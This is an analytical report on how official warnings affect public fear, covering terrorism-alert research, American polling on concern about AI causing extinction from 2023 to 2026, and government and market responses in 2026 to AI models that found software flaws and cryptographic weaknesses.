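These figures probably overstate the effect of the warnings. Warnings and fear were both high after September 2001 and both declined over the following years, so they would correlate somewhat even if no warning had frightened anyone. February 2003 was also the month before the United States invaded Iraq, so people had other reasons to expect trouble. Davis and Silver's comparison of one week with the next is less prone to this problem and shows a smaller effect that soon faded.

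Television amplified the warnings. Nacos and colleagues found that all 23 reports of a raised alert, national or local, led the evening news, compared with 13% of reports of a lowered one. The networks spent an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds on a raised national alert and 1 minute 34 seconds on a lowered one. NBC's evening news once did not mention that the level had come down. A government that wanted to calm people about AI might also struggle to get coverage, unless its reassurance was dramatic enough to be news.

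### What the alerts did for the president

Voters have a reason to doubt a government's warnings if those warnings make its leader more popular. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes a study by Robb Willer, then a graduate student, who compared terror alerts with Gallup polls from February 2001 to May 2004. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after an alert. Nacos and colleagues also found that his approval was higher in months with more official warnings.

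Davis and Silver found no such gain, except when Bush gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum in March 2003 and then invaded Iraq. They conclude that presidents gain from decisive action rather than from vague alarms. But they could easily have missed a rise as small as the one Willer found. If researchers interview 500 people before an alert and 500 after it, the margin of error on the change is about six points.

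Fear of terrorism helped Bush only at first. In a national survey soon after the 2001 attacks, 93% of the people most worried about terrorism approved of his performance, against 76% of those who weren't worried at all. In Michigan in spring 2004, 29% of the most worried approved, against 59% of the unworried. The two surveys worded the approval question differently, but that can hardly explain the reversal. By 2004 many Americans blamed Bush for the war in Iraq, and a frightened voter could see him as part of the danger.

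*Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (Vanderbilt University, 2009) describes research in which the threat of terrorism led people to blame Bush less for failures such as the faulty intelligence on Iraq. At the time, a new book by Tom Ridge, Bush's former homeland security secretary, had revived the question of whether the administration had pushed to raise the alert level for political reasons. People who believe it did should give the next warning less weight.

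### Whether AI warnings would work the same way

Officials who warn about terrorism or AI draw on secret information, so the public has to trust much of what they say. Their warnings also tend to be vague about what ordinary people should do. An official AI warning might therefore raise concern by a few points for about a week.

But Americans had seen the attacks of September 2001 on television, so an alert reminded them of something real. No AI catastrophe has happened. A terrorism alert also covers only the next few weeks, and people can relax when those weeks pass quietly. If the warning is that humans may lose control of AI by 2040, that relief is many years away. People might stay worried for longer than they would after a terrorism alert, or they might treat it as another distant problem and soon forget it.

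AI also lacks a visible attacker. *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes* argues that people rally behind a president in a crisis more out of anger than anxiety. It is much easier to be angry with Chinese hackers than with software, so a leader who hopes to become more popular by warning about AI has a reason to talk about China.

When the head of an AI company says that his product might kill everyone, many listeners hear a boast about how powerful it is, even though he seems to be speaking against his own interest, which should make him unusually believable. An official who repeats the warning could settle their doubts, because a government has no product to sell. But some of the security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that the government couldn't evaluate AI systems independently. A listener who knows this may think the official is only repeating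 what the company said.

Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that the many warnings from prominent people since ChatGPT's launch have raised public interest in regulating AI.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a government official gave a warning about AI and then measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, measured a similar outcome when it tested how news articles and videos affected people's awareness that AI might cause human extinction. However, it compared media items, not official speakers.

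A suitable experiment would have six groups. One would read a neutral text about AI, and the other five would read the same warning, attributed to an unnamed report, a company head, a Republican official, a Democratic official, or both officials together. It would be hard to find wording that all of these people have really used. The China study used wording from intelligence reports published under both presidents. Inventing a statement would deceive participants, and labelling it fictitious, as Battiston and colleagues did, would weaken the cue.

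Researchers could borrow questions from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which asked experts and US voters about 18 risks. Respondents rated each risk's likelihood from 0 to 100% and its impact from negligible to catastrophic. Asking about both hacking and loss of control would show whether a warning about one makes the other seem more likely. A second interview two weeks later would show whether the warning's effect had faded, as it did with the terrorism alerts.

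Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of the people who read the neutral text put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more, and that an official warning raises this share to 53%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

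where p is 0.5, d is the difference of 0.03, and the two numbers in brackets correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. This comes to about 4,360 people per group, or roughly 26,000 for all six. If the warning raised the share by five points instead, 1,570 per group would do.

Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 people per group. On a yes-or-no question, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of nearly ten percentage points or more, so it could easily miss the effect of a speaker who changed the answers of one person in twenty.

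Testing whether a warning divides the parties takes even more people. Researchers would have to compare its effect on Democrats with its effect on Republicans, and each of those effects comes from half the sample. Detecting a three-point difference between the two effects would take more than 17,000 people per group, four times as many as detecting a three-point effect in the whole sample. If researchers asked everyone for an estimate both before and after the warning, and the two answers correlated at 0.7, they would need about half as many participants. However, some people would repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

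## How public fear of AI has moved since 2023

Polls that repeat a question in the same words are the best available record of how public fear has changed. Since April 2023 the polling firm YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov repeated the question that November. Later figures are in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for late 2024, YouGov (2025) for June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) for spring 2026. Quinnipiac University has repeated a broader question, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

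| Answer | Poll | Dates | Americans polled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| The same | YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| The same | MarketingProfs | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| The same | YouGov | 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| The same | YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |
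| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | adults | 44% |
| The same | Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | 55% |
| The same | Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | adults | 53% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. By spring 2026 it had regained nearly all of them.

### How much of the movement is chance

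YouGov interviews people who have volunteered for its online panel, then counts some answers more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the country. In the spring 2026 poll, one person's answer could count for as little as 0.05 of an average answer or as much as five. This makes the result less precise than the number of interviews suggests. If a share p of n people give an answer, the margin of error is approximately

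1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1 + s²) ÷ n]

where s is the standard deviation of the weights. With p at 0.5, n at 1,099 and s at 0.809, this gives 3.8 percentage points, the margin that YouGov publishes. If every answer counted equally, it would be 3.0.

A change between two polls has a larger margin, because both polls can be wrong. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. YouGov puts the June margin at about four points. If the March margin was the same, the margin on the change is

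√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

The six-point rise is only just larger than that. YouGov also rounds to whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could have been just over five points. These two polls alone don't clearly show a real increase.

The longer movements are more certain. If the other polls had similar weights, the ten-point fall to late 2024 has a margin of error of about four points, and the nine-point recovery has a margin of a little over five. Between April 2023 and spring 2026, the figure fell by one point with a margin of about four, so the true change could be anywhere from a five-point fall to a three-point rise.

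These margins cover only random sampling error. People who join online panels may be either more or less worried about AI than people who don't, in ways that weighting doesn't correct. That would bias every figure in the series by a similar amount, but it would distort the trend less.

### What officials were doing between the polls

American concern did not rise in the months when politicians talked most about extinction. Between the first two polls, Sunak and von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, Amodei testified to Congress, Biden signed his order on AI, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration. On 20 November 2023, less than three weeks after Bletchley, the share of Americans concerned about extinction was three points lower than in April, a difference about as large as its margin of error. But the share who were not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23%, which is hard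 to explain by chance.

These figures don't show that the warnings had no effect or put people off, because nobody knows what the November figure would have been without them. ChatGPT was no longer new, and concern might have dropped to 40% if the politicians had said nothing. The April figure may also have been unusually high, because YouGov took that poll less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a pause. Many Americans probably never heard what Sunak said at the Royal Society.

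The warnings may also have had an effect that wore off before anyone measured it. A five-point rise that faded within a week, like the one after American terrorism alerts, would have been gone by 20 November. Even a pollster who interviewed 1,100 people just before a summit and another 1,100 just after would have trouble detecting a rise that size, because the margin of error on the change would be more than five points.

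Polls give little support to the idea that concern fell in 2024 because people got used to chatbots. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, well above the average of 36%. Using the tools may still calm people over time, though, because the frequent users in 2023 were probably younger than average, and young people were more worried to begin with.

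Fear of AI grew in 2025 even though officials gave few warnings and the Trump administration was promoting AI. Between March and June, concern about extinction rose by six percentage points, and YouGov recorded five-point rises in the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the loss of face-to-face contact. Warnings about extinction would not obviously make people worry more about losing face-to-face contact.

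The rise may have occurred because the June sample happened to include more worriers, which would have raised all the answers at once. However, figures from a new sample in spring 2026 were within a point of June's on all four worries, and within two points on extinction. Most of the rise therefore looks like a real and general turn against AI. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society went from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Some people who tell pollsters they are worried about extinction may partly be expressing a dislike of AI.

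Quinnipiac's figures hardly changed between March and September 2026, despite the summer's hacking incident, the companies' calls for a slowdown and the president's denial. People's reactions to these events may have offset one another. The question was also about day-to-day life, and people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

### Concern, likelihood and risk

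Polls taken between August 2025 and October 2026 put the share of Americans who fear that AI could wipe out humanity anywhere from 16% to 73%, but the highest and lowest figures measure quite different things. The lowest comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two figures in between come from a single question that the research firm Public First asked for Politico, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

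| Answer | Poll | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | The Blaze | September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | March to April 2026 | 45% |
| At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | The Blaze | September 2026 | 37% |
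| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | 33% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Jain | May to June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov | August 2025 | 16% |

Much of the range in poll results comes from whether the question asks what AI "could" do or what it "will" do. In August 2023, YouGov asked whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, and 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the radio station WIOD. In YouGov's polls that April and November, fewer than half of Americans were concerned that AI *will* end the human race.

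The answer options in a poll also affect how its results are reported. In the Politico poll, 17% of people thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could accurately write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear the end of humanity, depending on which answers are included. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and the other 37% chose a stronger one.

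In April 2023, YouGov retested its question about AI causing human extinction, after critics suggested that the first poll had put ideas into people's heads. In that poll, the question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Within days, YouGov asked a new sample of 1,000 people without those two questions. The new poll listed eight other ways humanity might end and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction. The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls, so the earlier questions apparently made little difference.

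Some people will express concern about almost any disaster that a pollster names, so it helps to compare the AI figure with those for the other eight causes. About two thirds of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same proportion about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. But 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine causes.

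Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked the same people how concerned they were about the end of the human race. 43% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it. If concern followed probability, the general question would have drawn at least as much concern, because AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov attributes the gap to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than a general one that includes it. The pattern appeared again in early 2026, when YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would, although that difference could be chance.

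Concern and likelihood also differ by cause. In April 2023, 44% of people called it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% and 42%, presumably because many believers expect such an end without dreading it. (The 44% can't be compared with Jain's 27% to show that fewer people now think extinction likely. Jain's poll asked a different question, and asked it of registered voters.)

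People express concern about AI much less often when they have to choose between dangers than when they are asked about it directly. In June 2025, 43% told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. In August, YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% picked robots and AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and asteroids (22%).

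Adding arguments to a poll question may change the answers less than changing what it asks. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the fears in the open letter, and 60% when it also included what the letter's critics said.

### When liberals and conservatives diverged

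In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise adds less than five points to the national figure, which a comparison of two ordinary polls could miss.

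Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) has yearly figures for Democrats and Republicans, which help to show when the two parties split. Its question is about daily life, not catastrophe.

| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
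| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Overall concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, because Republicans' concern fell by ten points while Democrats' rose by ten. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were clearly more concerned.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The gap in general concern therefore seems to have opened between Pew's 2025 survey and March 2026, about six months before Trump called the danger a hoax. It could be older, because Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and concerned Democrats may already have felt more strongly than concerned Republicans in 2025.

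The political gap on extinction probably appeared later. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned that AI would end the human race. But the poll included only about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans, so the four-point gap has a margin of error of almost ten points. On the earlier question about "a technology", the figures were 46% for Democrats and 37% for Republicans. A modest gap on extinction may well have existed by that spring, but it would have been much smaller than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives that September.

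Part of the difference comes from comparing parties in one poll and ideologies in the other. Pew Research Center found that concern about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Comparing all Democrats with all Republicans therefore combines the larger shifts at the ends of the spectrum with the stable views of moderates.

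The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of both 2024 Trump voters and those on the left thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. More people on the left (26%) than on the right (17%) chose the next answer, a significant risk. A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News, polling in the same week as Politico, reported that views of AI did not closely follow party.

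Cues from a president who promotes AI could explain the split. The timing fits Democrats well, since their concern did not start to rise until after 2024. It fits Republicans less well, because four points of their ten-point drop in concern came by 2024, when Biden was still president. Conservatives' concern about extinction has also barely changed, even though they have become more comfortable with AI in daily life.

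Democrats may be responding to worries about jobs as well as to the president. The share of Democrats who expect AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share stayed around 70%. People who fear for their jobs could come to distrust AI and the companies that make it, and then believe worse things about both.

Nationally, the share of adults concerned that AI would end the human race barely changed between April 2023 (46%) and spring 2026 (45%), but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 60% to 43% among adults under 30 and rose from 30% to 44% among those aged 65 and over. The samples for each age group are small, with margins of error of seven to nine points in the later poll, but the 30-point gap between the two groups has disappeared.

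### The danger people have in mind

Americans worry far less about AI causing human extinction than about several of its other risks. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 56% about political propaganda and 54% about the loss of privacy. Security dangers came in between, with 44% very concerned about harmful weapons and 39% about crime.

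In the same poll, 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions. That resembles loss of control, but it can happen without an AI system resisting anyone, such as when a bank lets software refuse loans without a person checking. Some of the people who tell pollsters that humans must stay in control of AI are probably thinking of cases like this.

More Americans fear people using AI to do harm than AI acting alone, as Quinnipiac's forced-choice question showed. Many have a foreign government in mind. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition. In it, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely.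 Semafor reported the results in October 2025 in *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*.

No poll on extinction has produced a figure near 87%, but extinction is a far more extreme outcome than an "attack", which could be anything from a hacked water company to a war. Twenty years also leaves plenty of time for one to happen. A respondent could answer "very likely" and still think the country would recover within a week.

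The Gallup survey also shows that fear of other countries can make people more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI at home. Americans opposed developing AI-powered autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%, but supported it by 53% to 32% when asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Most people in the CBS News poll likewise thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, despite their worries about it.

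Americans were divided on whether AI would improve national security (37%) or make it worse (41%), and Democrats, women and younger adults were more pessimistic. Expecting a foreign attack was common in all these groups. A government warning therefore can't add much to the 87% who already expect one, although it might persuade some of the 44% who called an attack "somewhat likely" that it is very likely.

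## Official warnings about AI hacking and code-breaking in 2026

Officials warned twice in 2026 about something an AI system had already done. In April they warned about a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In December they warned about weaknesses that AI had helped find in encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and bank details private. Warnings like these give people more to judge than a general statement that AI may one day be dangerous.

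### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. These organisations were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

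On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to make sure they were preparing for Mythos and similar models. Anonymous sources disclosed the meeting to reporters later that week. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) presents it as an emergency, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett made it sound more routine. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him telling Fox News that the bankers were in town anyway and that the administration was taking steps to keep the public safe.

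Bessent had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic. In March, after a directive from the president, he had announced that the Treasury would stop using the company's products.

German banks were soon consulting authorities and security experts about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. In Britain, a branch of the domestic intelligence service MI5 contacted companies that run essential services, from nuclear power to telecoms. Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico, describes these contacts and a conference in Glasgow that month. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI let attackers find and exploit existing flaws on a large scale. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, instead stressed that AI could also find and repair flaws faster than any person.

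Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview itself, so it could do more than repeat the company's claims. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a "step up" over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn presented the same test as inconclusive. Both descriptions are fair, because the model broke into weakly defended networks much faster than a human could, but the test didn't show whether it could break into a well-defended one.

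After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that leaders had months, not years, to prepare for attacks using the most advanced AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the agencies named no company.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some people suspected from the start that Anthropic was advertising. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that the company was praising a model outsiders couldn't evaluate. The sceptic also asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped. Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, added that an AI system doesn't need general intelligence to cause harm. Others pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview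 on a range of hacking tests and whose launch had not led to a catastrophe.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to critics who thought the press and his explainer video had exaggerated the danger. He was "50/50" on whether they were right.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which separates finding a software flaw from using it to break in. It concluded that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real and large. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

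The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of newly recorded flaws jumped after Project Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search. A larger search would find more flaws even if the searchers had become no better at finding them.

The officials who told banks to prepare were therefore responding to a real advance, although the thousands of flaws, Anthropic's most quotable evidence, supported that conclusion less strongly than they seemed to. A seven-month lead also suggests that, on the existing trend, other companies' models would have matched Mythos before the end of the year. This justified warning banks about AI hacking in general rather than treating Mythos as a unique menace.

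### Two sets of findings about encryption

Anthropic had also been testing Mythos Preview on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two cryptographic methods. The attacks did not put any working system at risk.

Rumours of something bigger began in late November. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, starts its timeline on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies almost certainly had major discoveries they had not announced. The next day, *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough, according to Mallory Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Some people soon said that AI had "cracked" encryption, but nothing the companies or officials later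 announced supported that.

On 30 November Anthropic published papers about the mathematics behind "post-quantum" encryption standards, which governments and companies are adopting because future quantum computers could break many older methods. The main paper described an attack on this mathematics. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences but lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of mathematics. Outside cryptographers who had seen the work in advance also found no practical way to break the encryption.

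Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography already in use. These discoveries were separate from the papers, and the companies had not made them public. Readers could easily confuse the two because the agencies named neither the companies nor the cryptography.

| | Published on 30 November | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
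| Concerns | The newer, post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet |
| What outsiders can check | The papers | Neither the methods nor which algorithms are weak |
| Official assessment | No loss of confidence in the new standards | New and valid, but no immediate and widespread threat |

### Urgent but not alarmed

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified networks for the US government, called the discoveries a significant threat and told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models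 Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the news agency Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

The NSA's advice to owners of military networks can be reconciled with the reassurance given to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they have the means. A spy's name that must stay secret for thirty years is therefore already at some risk, while last week's grocery order is not. Replacing encryption also takes years, so owners of military networks have to start long before adversaries can break it. Most people came across the NSA's advice in the news, next to the reassurance meant for everyone.

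The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies also said in their joint statement that they expected these AI capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals and hostile countries.

The next day, the standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, and it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their adoption. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods but gave no dates. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST posted its statement late in the day, without technical details or a link from its home page. He says the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy, which left everyone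 else to piece the story together.

British officials gave the public more information. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* also quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted people to be concerned but "not be alarmed". LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that Horne asked for urgency without panic.

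No leading British politician in these reports denied the danger. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the government "sleepy" and said its 2031 target for moving to new encryption was too late, while Zia Yusuf of Reform UK said the country was "wholly unprepared". The politicians disagreed about how fast to respond, much as the indexing hypothesis would predict when officials accept that a threat is real.

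Technology companies gave the same mixed message, but less smoothly. Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice in a short, sober statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). But Matthew Prince, the head of the website-protection company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something, that it was a big deal and that he couldn't give all the details yet. He then told people simply to follow the NSA's guidance. The security consultant Adam Shostack calls this a retreat in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

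On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. They confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their discoveries, which were unrelated to the papers of 30 November. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They would not publish their methods but were moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing the American outlet Axios, describes the announcement as an attempt to calm fears.

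### What the headlines kept and lost

Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that it was unclear whether the NSA meant Anthropic's papers, and noted that the agency had referred to several companies. The UK's cyber agency clarified this the next day, when Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. Martin (2026) put the distinction in his headline, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

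Other reporters linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's published research. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the research as an example of the advances behind the warning. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says only that the warning "followed" the papers, which is true but suggests the same link.

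This confusion could make the news sound worse or better than it was. A reader who thought the papers had prompted the NSA's warning would mistake a theoretical result for an urgent threat. Knodel, however, concluded from cryptographers' reassuring assessment of the papers that there was plenty of time to change over. Those cryptographers had assessed only what Anthropic published, and Whitehouse confirmed a separate discovery on the day Knodel was writing.

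Editors also drew opposite headlines from the same official text. HeadTopics' *White House and NSA Say AI Isn't an Immediate Threat to Cryptography*, a summary of a Bitcoin Magazine story, leads with the reassurance. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low* says the NSA and technology companies warn that AI "could crack" the currency's defences, and the article mentions further down that officials saw no immediate, widespread threat. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote of fears of a "Bitcoin Doomsday", while the *New York Times* headline said agencies and companies were urging upgrades as concerns about AI grew. Shostack calls both stories breathless, though the *Times* headline was close to what officials had said.

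Some of the reporting went further than the statements. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* opens by saying the companies had warned that the encryption underpinning the internet was "no longer safe", when they had only asked organisations to hurry.

### The fall in Bitcoin

The price of Bitcoin, the largest digital currency, reflected the alarm immediately. Bitcoin owners use digital signatures to prove that they may spend their coins, so anyone who could forge those signatures could steal the coins. On 3 December the price fell to about $51,000, its lowest in over two years, from more than $59,000 the day before, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

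Traders' estimate of the chance that Bitcoin would become worthless almost certainly rose by less than the 14% fall in its price suggests. If they cared only about that chance, the fall would mean they had raised their estimate by roughly 14 percentage points. But many traders had borrowed money to bet on a rise, and exchanges sold their holdings automatically as the price dropped. IBTimes Australia's *Bitcoin Plunges to 28-Month Low Near $52,000* puts these forced closures at $1.82 billion within 24 hours, of which $1.65 billion had been bets on higher prices. Traders may also sell because they expect others to panic, even if the mathematics doesn't worry them.

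Analysts also offered other explanations, including a strong dollar and high interest rates. ITWeb's *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* adds a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October. But these don't explain why QRL, a currency marketed as safe from quantum computers, gained 53%, or why Cloudflare's shares gained 12.5%. Investors seem to have been moving money out of assets that looked vulnerable to code-breaking, so the warning probably caused a good part of the fall.

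It is harder to say how much of Bitcoin's fall officials caused. UNN's *Bitcoin has plunged to a two-year low* (2026) quotes a market professional who blames a new wave of selling on the eight companies' statement, even though the statement contained little except support for the government's advice.

Reassurance had much less effect on Bitcoin's price. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin had fallen to about $43,300 by Saturday 5 December. It rose to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had still not said whether the type of cryptography Bitcoin uses was among the weak ones, which is what its owners most wanted to know.

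### What officials added to the companies' claims

In April, officials drew attention to a claim Anthropic had already made publicly, and added some evidence. The US government's meeting with bankers showed that officials took the claim seriously, but not that it was true. The AI Security Institute's test was better evidence because the testers had seen the model work and published its limits as well as its strengths.

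In December the US government spoke before the companies had said anything in public about the withheld findings, so its announcement was hard to mistake for advertising. But the announcement was not really independent of the companies. The three agencies had reached their assessment together with them, and the companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so although the British and American governments agreed, both may have been relying on a single source.

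Bitcoin was still above $59,000 on 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its papers, and collapsed only after the NSA's warning. Traders may take an official warning more seriously than a company's, but the NSA was warning about cryptography in use today, while Anthropic had written about a theoretical attack on the cryptography meant to replace it. Traders might have sold just as quickly if a company had announced the withheld findings first.

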